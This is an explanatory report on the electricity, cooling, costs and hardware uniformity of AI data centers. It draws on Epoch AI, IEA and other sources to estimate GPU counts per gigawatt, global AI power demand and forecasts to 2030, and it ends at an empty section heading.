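# The power and infrastructure that AI compute needs, and how uniform its hardware is

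## What an AI data center consists of

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that holds the computers companies use to train and run AI models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, counts several buildings as one data center if they are close together (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or operator, and run chips specialized for AI. One site in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as the city of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

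An AI data center contains thousands of near-identical cabinets standing in rows. Some people conclude from this that a company can add computing capacity about as fast as it can copy one design and pay for more power. Judging that claim requires knowing what else is on the site. It also requires understanding the units, because two published figures for the same site can differ by 40 percent and both be correct.

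Engineers size a data center by its power, the rate at which its equipment uses energy. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws a steady one gigawatt uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) in an hour and 8,760 GWh in a year. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. That is an average draw of about 1.2 kW, so one gigawatt equals the average draw of a little over 800,000 homes.

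### From the chip to the campus

The basic component of an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Operators usually install accelerators in racks, which are cabinets of servers that share power, cooling and networking.

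Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is the usual example of an AI rack. *Hardware*, a page of Nvidia's manual for its own version of the system, lists the contents. Each compute tray, a flat drawer less than two inches high, holds four Blackwell GPUs and two general-purpose processors (CPUs). The rack has eighteen of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches that connect all 72 GPUs to one another, so software can treat the rack almost as a single large processor. The rack is a little over two meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor. It draws more than 100 kW, while racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kW, as Epoch AI notes.

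(A warning about counting. Nvidia joins two GPUs and one CPU into a unit that it calls a GB200 "superchip", so a rack holds 36 superchips but 72 GPUs. A report of "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In the experience of the analysts behind Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it usually means 50,000.)

Nvidia packs the chips this tightly so that copper cables can connect them. At the speeds involved, copper works over a couple of meters at most. Beyond that the signal has to travel by optical fiber, and the devices that convert it to light and back cost money, use power and add delay (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*).

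Racks stand side by side in rows. At Fairwater, Microsoft's newest design for AI sites, each rack takes about 140 kW and each row 1,360 kW (Microsoft, *Infinite scale*, 2025), so a row holds nine or ten racks. Rows fill a data hall, a large room, and several halls make a building. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that one of Microsoft's standard cloud buildings had 48 MW for its computers, in five halls of 9.6 MW. Each hall contained four "pods", each with its own generators, transformer and batteries. Dividing a hall into pods helps with purchasing as well as engineering, because a builder can use 3 MW generators of a kind that many other industries buy, which are easier to get than larger custom units.

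Buildings made for AI are bigger. One two-story structure at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin has 194.4 MW of data halls, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*. The Abilene campus has eight buildings of 103 MW each.

Besides racks and a power supply, an AI data center needs networks between the racks, storage, and a large amount of steel and piping. The switches inside a rack connect only the hardware in that rack. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which describes the company's reference design for groups of eight racks, lists three more networks: one for traffic between GPUs in different racks, one for storage and everyday management, and one for the small controllers that supervise each machine. Microsoft built Fairwater on two floors because racks arranged in three dimensions need shorter cables. Training data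 also needs storage, and Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* reports that Fairwater's storage and general computing facility is as long as five football fields. The Wisconsin project took 26.5 million pounds of structural steel and 72.6 miles of mechanical piping, according to CRN.

### How electricity reaches the chip

The need to limit power loss in wires explains most of the electrical equipment. For a given amount of power, a higher voltage means a lower current. The loss in a wire rises with the square of the current (I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance), so halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high for as long as they safely can and lower it in stages as the power nears the machines. Ontiveros and colleagues describe these stages for a large American site.

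The site takes power from a transmission line at 138,000 volts or more. Transformers at a substation on or beside the campus lower this to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. A transformer is a simple device, two copper coils around a steel core, but large ones are usually custom-made for their line. A transformer's rating, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), is slightly higher than the number of megawatts (MW) it can usefully deliver. A campus that needs 150 MW could run on two 80 MVA transformers, and its owner would commonly buy a third in case one fails.

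The power then goes through switchgear, metal enclosures of circuit breakers, meters and switches that divide the supply and send it toward each hall, normally by two routes. Near the hall, smaller transformers of about 3 MVA lower the voltage again, to 415 volts.

Each of the smaller transformers has a backup diesel generator beside it, typically of 2 to 3 MW, about as powerful as a locomotive engine. If the grid fails, an automatic switch moves the load to the generator, which needs about a minute to start and reach full output. Until then, a bank of batteries called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the computers running. It reacts within about 10 milliseconds and can carry the load for five to ten minutes.

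From there, solid metal bars called busways carry the power above the racks along each row. In the NVL72, power shelves inside the rack convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and pass it down another metal bar to the trays. Converters on the tray then lower the voltage to roughly 12 volts and finally to about 1 volt at the chip (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). A Blackwell GPU uses about 1.2 kW, so at 1 volt it draws more than a thousand amperes. Designers therefore put the last converter as close to the chip as they can.

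Some of this chain is optional. At its Fairwater site in Atlanta, Microsoft left out the UPS, the on-site generators and the duplicate power feeds for the GPUs, and reports that this saved money and time. It could do so because it chose a location with a dependable grid connection, which it says can provide 99.99 percent availability at the cost of 99.9 percent. Availability of 99.99 percent means about 53 minutes without power a year, compared with nearly nine hours at 99.9 percent. A company could not count on the same saving at a site with a less dependable grid.

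AI sites also need to smooth out swings in their power draw, which ordinary data centers can mostly do without. When tens of thousands of GPUs start and pause together on one training job, the site's draw on the grid rises and falls with them. Microsoft reduces these swings with software that inserts filler work during lulls, power limits built into the GPUs, and on-site energy storage.

### How the heat gets out

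Nearly all the power a rack draws becomes heat. The Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) estimates that air can cool racks of about 20 to 30 kW, or perhaps 50 kW with a heat exchanger mounted at the back. An NVL72 rack produces more than 100 kW of heat, so it needs liquid cooling.

Coolant flows through metal cold plates fixed directly onto the GPUs and CPUs. A vertical pipe called a manifold supplies all the trays in the rack, and couplings let technicians detach a tray without draining the system. The warmed coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit, a set of pumps and a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the building's separate water loop. Supermicro, a server maker, offers a 250 kW unit with its version of the rack, while other units handle more than a megawatt and serve many racks. Fans cool the networking and storage parts in Nvidia's trays, so the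 hall also needs air conditioning.

The building's water then has to release its heat outdoors, usually through a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main types. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a tower where some of the water evaporates, and it removes roughly seven units of heat for each unit of electricity. A 50 MW data center that relies on this type and runs at 60 percent of capacity might use 657 million liters of water a year. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils and evaporates no water, but it is less efficient. On a 35°C day, a large one draws 500 kW to remove 2 MW of heat, or four units of heat for each unit of electricity.

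Operators can therefore use more electricity to save water, or the reverse, and the right choice depends on the climate and local politics. Fairwater uses a sealed loop. Microsoft estimates that the initial fill takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year and expects it to last six years or more. In Wisconsin, 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool the heat exchangers along the outside of the building, according to Data Center Frontier.

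This outdoor machinery is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI counts the chillers and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from that estimates the power of the computers inside. It thinks four out of five of these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates are more certain when the owner has disclosed the number of chips.

### IT power, facility power and nameplate capacity

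Published figures for a site's "capacity" refer to several different quantities. IT power, or critical IT capacity, is what the computing equipment (servers, network switches and storage) can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, electrical losses, lighting and everything else on the site. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, each watt of IT power requires another 0.4 watts for cooling and other overhead.

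Companies normally advertise their average PUE over the year, which for Google was 1.09 in 2025. Builders, however, have to provide for the hottest afternoon. To estimate peak demand, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for "hyperscalers" (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that run enormous fleets of their own data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else.

The gap between IT power and facility power is large enough to distort comparisons between sites. The developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, describes it as 1.4 GW, meaning IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts this to about 2 GW of facility power, since Texas summers are hot and the site will use a closed cooling loop. Comparing the 1.4 GW with another site's facility power would therefore understate Shackelford County by almost a third.

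Nameplate capacity is the most that a generator or a piece of equipment is rated to deliver or draw, and it can be far higher than actual use. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, has eight power shelves of 33 kW each, or 264 kW in total, but half are backups, so the rack can rely on 132 kW. Nvidia gives the rack's consumption as approximately 120 kW, Supermicro gives 125 to 135 kW for its own version, and Microsoft plans for about 140 kW. Average use is lower still, because the machines are not always busy. Epoch AI assumes 71 percent utilization in a cost model of a 1 GW site.

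Epoch AI estimated how an AI data center's power is divided at peak operation by multiplying three ratios, based mostly on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server uses 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, all IT equipment uses 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility uses 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. Together, these ratios mean that a site must supply 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs consume.

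| Part of the site | Share of facility power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other server parts (CPUs, links between chips, fans) | 22% |
| Other IT equipment (switches between servers, management machines) | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 29% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb that cooling normally accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the last row, which would make it roughly a fifth of the site's total power draw. The GPUs' share depends on the building as well as the chip, and rises from 41 to 48 percent with a hyperscaler's ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.4.

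### What a gigawatt costs

Estimates of construction cost have the same problem with units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Almost all of the difference comes from the change of unit, since $44 billion divided by the 1.14 ratio above is $38.6 billion. Both estimates come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

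Other estimates are higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on Investing.com, reports about $35 billion per gigawatt from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was referring to later, more expensive chips. The manufacturer Foxconn has since estimated up to $47 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which together would cost $32 billion, or 69 percent of the total.

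Computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center, according to figures from Epoch AI and Foxconn. Bernstein's split is more even, with $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure for each GB200 rack. On these figures, a third or more of the cost goes to things other than chips and electricity.

Hardware makes up a larger share of the cost over the life of the site than it does up front, because it ages faster than the building. Epoch AI converts each dollar of purchase price to a yearly cost of 24 cents for servers and 13 cents for facilities. In its model, a site with 1 GW of IT power would cost its owner about $8.5 billion a year in total. Electricity would account for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7 percent, at the model's average industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator could therefore afford to pay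 considerably more for power that arrives sooner.

### How many GPUs a gigawatt can run

These figures are enough for a rough calculation. Take a site with 1 GW of facility power and an overhead of 1.3, which is the typical factor in Epoch AI's announcement of its database:

- 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 769 MW of IT power
- 769,000 kW ÷ 132 kW per rack ≈ 5,800 racks
- 5,800 racks × 72 ≈ 420,000 GPUs

Bernstein's numbers imply nearly the same count. Its $35 billion per gigawatt, divided by its $5.9 million per rack, is about 5,900 racks.

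But 420,000 GPUs is too many, because the calculation doesn't include the power used by the switches between racks or by the management machines. Dividing by 1.14 to account for these gives about 5,100 racks and 368,000 GPUs.

The Abilene site makes a good test. It is the first location of Stargate, a program of data centers for OpenAI, and its developer, Crusoe, has disclosed both the power of each building and the number of GPUs inside. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 MW of IT power per building and about 50,000 GPUs in the first. Put 103 MW through the same steps, with the allowance for networking, and the answer is 684 racks and 49,300 GPUs, within 2 percent of the disclosed figure. Without the allowance it would be about 56,000. (The site's cost is no test of the cost figures. The $31.2 billion that Epoch AI gives for Abilene is its standard rate applied to the site's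 824 MW.)

The overhead ratio of 1.3 is less accurate. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power for a building at Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, or 1.43 times the IT power. At this ratio, a gigawatt of facility power in Abilene runs about 340,000 GPUs. A hyperscaler with a ratio of 1.2 could run almost 400,000 of the same chips per gigawatt, in the same racks.

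## How much electricity AI compute uses

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold enough AI chips to need about 30 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, electricity demand peaks at about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put AI's worldwide draw at tens of gigawatts. The draw has probably grown a good deal since 2025, because the power that AI data centers require has been roughly doubling every year. Extrapolating at that rate gives a total close to 60 GW by the end of 2026.

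Data centers also run email, video streaming, online banking and much else. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates that all data centers together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh each) of electricity in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). That is about as much as Germany generates in a year. Data centers used 17 percent more electricity than in 2024, while the world's total demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Those built mainly for AI used 50 percent more than the year before.

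Data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used about 0.5 percent, or 155 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). In the United States, data centers use 5 percent of electricity, and AI-focused ones probably use about 2 percent. American air conditioning uses 12 percent and lighting 8 percent, by Ostrovsky's figures. For a utility, the share in its own territory matters more than these averages and can be much higher. Data centers use more than a fifth of all electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

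### Why 30 GW of capacity used less than 263 TWh

If 30 GW of equipment ran at full power for a year, it would use 30 × 8,760 = 262,800 GWh, or about 263 TWh. The 155 TWh above is 59 percent of that.

Much of the gap comes from timing. The 30 GW is a total for the end of the year, and many of the chips arrived during it. If capacity doubled in 2025, it started at 15 GW and averaged about 22 GW, which would use 190 TWh at full power. (Doubling is a reasonable guess. The IEA's satellite tracking found that the most advanced AI sites more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, a little faster than doubling every year.)

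Servers also draw less than their rated power, even under heavy load. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) studied servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia rates such a server at 10.2 kW. The researchers used power measurements that Brookhaven National Laboratory, run by the US government, had recorded from one of these servers while it trained AI models. Since companies train large models on many servers at once, they added public measurements from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that had run standard training benchmarks on clusters of similar machines. The models trained included an image classifier and two language models, GPT-3 and Llama.

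Even the most demanding tasks drew no more than 76 percent of a server's rated power on average, or about 7.8 kW. People often estimate a training run's energy by multiplying its hours by the hardware's rated power, but this was off by 27 to 37 percent in these tests. A formula that Newkirk and colleagues fitted to the number of calculations each server performed was off by about 11 percent. The tests were benchmarks on one generation of chip, so results could differ for commercial training on newer racks.

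Applying both corrections gives 190 × 0.76 ≈ 144 TWh, close to the 155 TWh estimate. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match. Some chips sit idle for part of the day, which would lower the result. Epoch AI also counts every AI chip sold, including those in ordinary data centers, while the 155 TWh covers only sites that focus on AI. Still, the calculation shows that the capacity and energy figures are compatible, and that a large stock of unused chips isn't needed to explain the difference.

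The load on AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. The site has to supply the peaks or cover them with batteries, so an average of 76 percent does not mean that a builder can order a quarter less power.

### How researchers make these estimates

Epoch AI's 30 GW comes from counting chips. Its analysts use manufacturers' financial documents to work out how many chips of each type the five largest makers sold each quarter. They multiply each count by the chip's rated power, and then by 2.5, roughly the ratio of facility power to GPU power calculated above. This method covers the whole world and doesn't depend on anyone disclosing a location. But it measures the power the chips would need if they all ran at full power at once, and it includes chips that buyers have not yet installed.

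The multiplier is also a weak point, because Epoch AI applies a ratio for GB200 racks to every chip, including Google's TPUs. With a hyperscaler's lower overhead, the multiplier would be about 2.1 and the world total about 25 GW. Smaller errors come from leaving out minor manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq, and from extrapolating some sales for the last quarter of 2025.

Satellite images and permits are better for showing where the power is and when it arrived. When Epoch AI launched its public database in late 2025, the 13 American data centers in it held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the database had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More than half of the world's AI computing power is therefore still missing, and a world total would need another method to estimate the rest. Cooling equipment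 on a roof also doesn't prove that the racks below it are running. New images and filings appear only occasionally, so Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it. Sites may therefore reach milestones later than the listed dates.

Electricity meters give the most accurate energy figures, but few readings are public. Newkirk and colleagues note that researchers usually cannot retrieve power measurements months or years after a training run. A company's annual electricity total may be public, but it doesn't separate AI from the company's other computing.

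Analysts therefore model the energy use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), another US government laboratory, starts from shipments of servers and other equipment, then makes assumptions about how heavily the machines are used and how much overhead energy each building adds. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA extends this approach to the whole world. The results depend heavily on those assumptions and on how many old servers are still in use.

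The data company S&P Global estimates that the world's data centers used 788 TWh in 2025, about 60 percent more than the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh, which is half to two thirds of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in method, since S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how much of it is in use. Neither organization publishes enough detail for outsiders to fully explain the gap.

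(Estimates used to be worse. Mytton reviewed 258 of them, published between 2007 and 2021, and found only two reliable sources. For the United States the main estimates now agree: for 2024 the IEA gives 183 TWh, and the Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI, a research body for the electricity industry, gives 177 to 192 TWh.)

Requests filed with utilities are the least reliable guide to actual demand. A developer who wants one data center can apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available first, and each utility will count the whole project. Some developers apply before they have land, money or a customer. Those who build often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, according to the IEA. In January 2026, the Texas grid operator ERCOT had requests for more than 230 GW of large new loads, mainly from data centers, compared with the state's record demand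 of 85 GW.

EPRI starts from existing data centers and announced construction projects, and assumes that only some of the announced ones will open. Of the main methods, Mytton considers this the best for planning a grid because it shows where developers want power, but points out that an announced project uses no electricity. Anyone who adds up developers' requests for power without allowing for projects that won't open will overestimate demand, possibly by several times.

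### Growth at the largest sites

The IT power of the largest single AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Its computing power has doubled about every seven months, according to a separate Epoch AI count that converts all chips into H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power). The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 by late May 2026, and sites owned by SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held it during that period.

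The difference between the two rates is about what better chips would produce:

- Doubling every 7 months means growth of 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year in computing power.
- Doubling every 10 months means growth of 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year in electrical power.
- 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43, so each watt does about 43 percent more computing every year.

Epoch AI separately estimates, from the specifications of leading chips, that their energy efficiency improves by about 40 percent a year. The match is reassuring, but both records are based on a small number of sites, and the site with the most electrical power is not always the one with the most computing power.

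The same pattern appears over a longer period. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and measured growth among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. Computing performance grew 2.5 times a year, with more chips and better chips contributing equally in proportional terms. Power grew 2.0 times a year and efficiency 1.34 times. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity but include many of the largest systems, which matter most for this trend. If these rates are right, growth in the power of the largest systems has sped up since 2024.

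### Why efficiency has not reduced total demand

Better software adds to the efficiency gains from better chips. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025.

For training, simple arithmetic explains this. The power a training run needs depends on how many calculations it involves, how many of them the hardware can do for each unit of energy, and how long the run lasts:

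growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency ÷ growth in duration

Epoch AI and EPRI found that the computing used to train the leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year. Chips have become 1.4 times as efficient each year, and training runs have become 1.26 to 1.5 times as long. Middle values imply that power grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4), close to the 2.2 they observed. If runs did not get longer, chips would have to become four to five times as efficient every year to hold power steady.

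Everyday use of AI has grown as well. According to the IEA, the largest AI companies reported about three times as many active users and five times as much revenue in the past year. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's figures. People also now give AI tasks that need more computing. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may call a model dozens of times where a chatbot would call it once.

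A single chatbot message uses very little electricity. Google reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a text prompt to its Gemini model in 2025, and estimates for ChatGPT are about 0.3 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Our World in Data cites IEA estimates that an agent's task uses about 1.1 Wh, or 50 Wh if the model also reasons at length. The IEA estimates count only the GPUs' electricity.

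The IEA estimates that replacing every ordinary internet search in the world with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use now. Short chat messages therefore can't account for the tens of gigawatts already in service. Most of that power must go to training, research experiments and heavier uses such as agents, video and long documents.

Owners have little reason to save power either, because electricity is about 7 percent of a site's yearly cost in the Epoch AI model described earlier, and servers are most of the cost. When more efficient chips become available, a company with a 1 GW connection will usually install enough of them to use the full 1 GW and sell more computing.

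In the 2010s, efficiency gains kept data centers' electricity consumption growing much more slowly than the use of digital services. Mytton attributes this largely to companies moving their work from their own inefficient server rooms into large, well-run cloud data centers. AI companies can't make the same saving because they were in efficient buildings from the start. Further gains will have to come from chips, models and scheduling, and they may increase total electricity consumption if people buy much more computing when its price falls. Mytton still doubts the highest forecasts, arguing that the cost of waste has always led operators to improve eventually.

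### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA expects data centers to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. It expects AI-focused data centers to use about three times as much as they did in 2025. These figures come from its central scenario, in which shortages of memory chips, gas turbines, transformers and grid connections hold back growth over the next few years. In its other scenarios, people adopt AI faster or more slowly, or efficiency improves more. The IEA thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it projects.

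EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, extrapolates from trends in computing. It projects that training runs will lengthen more slowly, by a factor of only about 1.15 a year, because companies don't want to wait many months for each new model. With that figure, the formula above gives annual growth in power of 4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 2.8 times. The paper's range is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would bring the largest training run to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. It considers more than 100 GW of capacity plausible worldwide for all AI uses, including more than 50 GW in the United States, but doesn't model in detail whether that much power could be supplied. Ostrovsky's newer extrapolation reaches 100 GW for the United States alone.

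The highest of these forecasts comes from the research organization RAND, which estimated that AI data centers might need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites this forecast.

The last column of the table shows how fast demand would have to grow each year to reach each forecast, calculated from the 2025 figures above, or from 185 TWh in 2024 for EPRI's forecast.

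| Forecast | Amount in 2030 | Main assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centers, world | 950 TWh | Shortages slow growth until 2030 | 14% |
| IEA, AI-focused data centers, world | about 465 TWh | Same | 25% |
| EPRI (2026), cited by Mytton, all data centers, US | 383–793 TWh | Only some announced projects open | 13–27% |
| Epoch AI with EPRI (2025), AI capacity, world | over 100 GW | Chip output and investment follow their trends | over 27% |
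| Ostrovsky, AI capacity, US | up to 100 GW | Current trend continues | up to 46%, if the US now has half the world's capacity |
| RAND, cited by ITU, AI capacity, world | up to 327 GW | Chip supply keeps growing exponentially | up to 61% |

Some of these forecasts are closer to each other than they look. If AI sites use 60 to 70 percent of their capacity over a year, the IEA's 465 TWh corresponds to about 75 to 90 GW, not far below the 100 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI thought plausible. The main disagreement is about how soon growth will slow. It has to slow at some point, because if 30 GW doubled every year, it would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, about a quarter of the average rate at which the world generated electricity in 2025.

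The IEA's forecasts have held up well so far, though over a short time. In April 2025 the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected about 945 TWh for 2030, and a year of new data has changed that figure by less than 1 percent. Growth in 2025 also matched the agency's projection.

Estimates of AI capacity have been less accurate, and mostly too low. The ITU expected about 21 GW in 2025, but Epoch AI, by counting chips, put it at 30 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI and EPRI started their forecast from 5 GW in the United States, which they took to be half of the world's AI capacity. That implies 10 GW worldwide in August 2025, a third of what Epoch AI counted for December. A few months of growth can explain only a small part of the difference. From 30 GW at the end of 2025, capacity would pass 100 GW before the end of 2027 if it kept doubling every year, and in 2030 if it grew by about 27 percent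 a year.

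## The view that AI compute is one standard unit repeated

How soon AI capacity passes 100 GW depends partly on how much of the construction repeats a standard design. Some people in the industry think nearly all of it could. On this view, a company that has designed one data hall well can order the parts for fifty and build them side by side, and capacity can grow about as fast as factories make the parts.

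The view combines the claims that a cluster of chips uses identical parts, that different data centers use the same design, and that each new generation of chips fits buildings made for the one before. A company can have one kind of uniformity without the others. Identical racks simplify wiring and spare parts in their own hall, but they save little at the next site if its engineers design it from scratch. Ordering electrical equipment in bulk two years ahead is a mistake if the equipment no longer suits the chips when it arrives.

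There is most evidence for uniformity within a site. The evidence for uniformity across sites is mixed, because large companies repeat their own designs but seldom share them. Uniformity over time is so far mostly a promise from suppliers. In 2025 Wade Vinson, a senior data center engineer at Nvidia, presented 5 MW building blocks meant to serve Blackwell, its successor Rubin and later chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA’s Vision for AI Factories*.

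### Why the chips in a cluster are alike

An AI model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in grids, or matrices. To process a word or part of an image, a chip multiplies a list of numbers representing it by one grid after another. Each multiplication consists of a huge number of small steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total), most of which don't depend on one another. A chip with thousands of circuits for this one operation can therefore do most of the computation for a language model, an image generator or a program that predicts protein structures. Pilz and colleagues included dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication and fast memory among their criteria for deciding whether an unfamiliar chip counted as an AI chip.

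Because the work is so similar, one product can dominate. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, Nvidia's V100 made up more than 90 percent of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. (These shares probably overstate Nvidia's lead, because Google published little about the TPUs it used internally.)

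Training gives a company another reason to buy identical chips. In the usual method, called synchronous training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different slice of the data. Each group calculates how the weights should change. The groups then exchange and average their results, and nobody starts the next step until the exchange is complete. The time for a step is therefore set by the slowest chip:

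step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) + time to exchange results

If 9,900 chips finish their share of a step in 1.0 seconds and another 100 need 1.2 seconds, every step takes 1.2 seconds, not counting the exchange. The cluster then does only 83 percent of the work it could do if all its chips were fast. Removing the 100 slow chips would raise that to about 99 percent. Engineers can instead give slower chips less work, but that complicates the software and makes the work harder to keep balanced.

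This argument applies to chips working on the same training run, so it gives a company no reason to match the chips at one site with those at another. It is also much weaker for serving users, since one rack can answer a question without waiting for another. Even large training clusters are not always uniform. Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, probably contained 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has more memory but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the hardware is less varied than this mixture suggests.

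Identical parts also simplify repairs, because any spare fits any slot. Technicians have to take out about 15 percent of the Blackwell GPUs that companies install, either to plug them back in or to return them, according to Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview. (Dylan Patel founded the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.)

### A few sellers and a few buyers

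Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published in November. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* similarly gives the company over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Voronoi's *Ranked* breaks down shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents:

| Chip designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
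|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The ranking at the top is reliable, but the smaller shares are rough. Chip companies don't consistently publish sales, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts most of its estimates within a factor of about 1.5 of the true value. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. The unit is also approximate because it compares chips only by their theoretical maximum speed, while memory and software also affect how useful a chip is.

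Nvidia's position may be weakening. AMD and other rivals were winning customers for their chips even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the fall of 2026. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* predicts that his resignation will help them. If rivals keep gaining customers, the hardware in data centers will become less uniform.

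Buyers are also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A company that builds dozens of sites can spread the cost of one good design over all of them and order equipment in quantities large enough to justify a production line.

The largest buyers of AI compute don't all use the same chips. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most AI computing power of any company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. Amazon installs its Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's. The industry therefore has several standard units, each with its own racks and cooling. This variety does little harm to a company repeating its own design, but it is more of a problem for a supplier that wants to sell one factory-made hall to everybody.

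### From identical parts to fast construction

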